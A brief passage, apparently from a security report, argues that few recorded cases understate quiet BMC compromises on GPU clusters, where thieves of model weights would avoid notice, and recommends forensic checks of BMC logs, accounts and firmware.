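The short list of cases is therefore reasonable evidence that noisy attacks are uncommon, but it is poor evidence about quiet ones. Quiet attacks matter more for a GPU cluster because someone stealing model weights would try not to be noticed. Whenever investigators examine a compromised server, they should also copy the BMC's log, list its accounts and compare its firmware with the manufacturer's original, reading the flash chip directly where they can.
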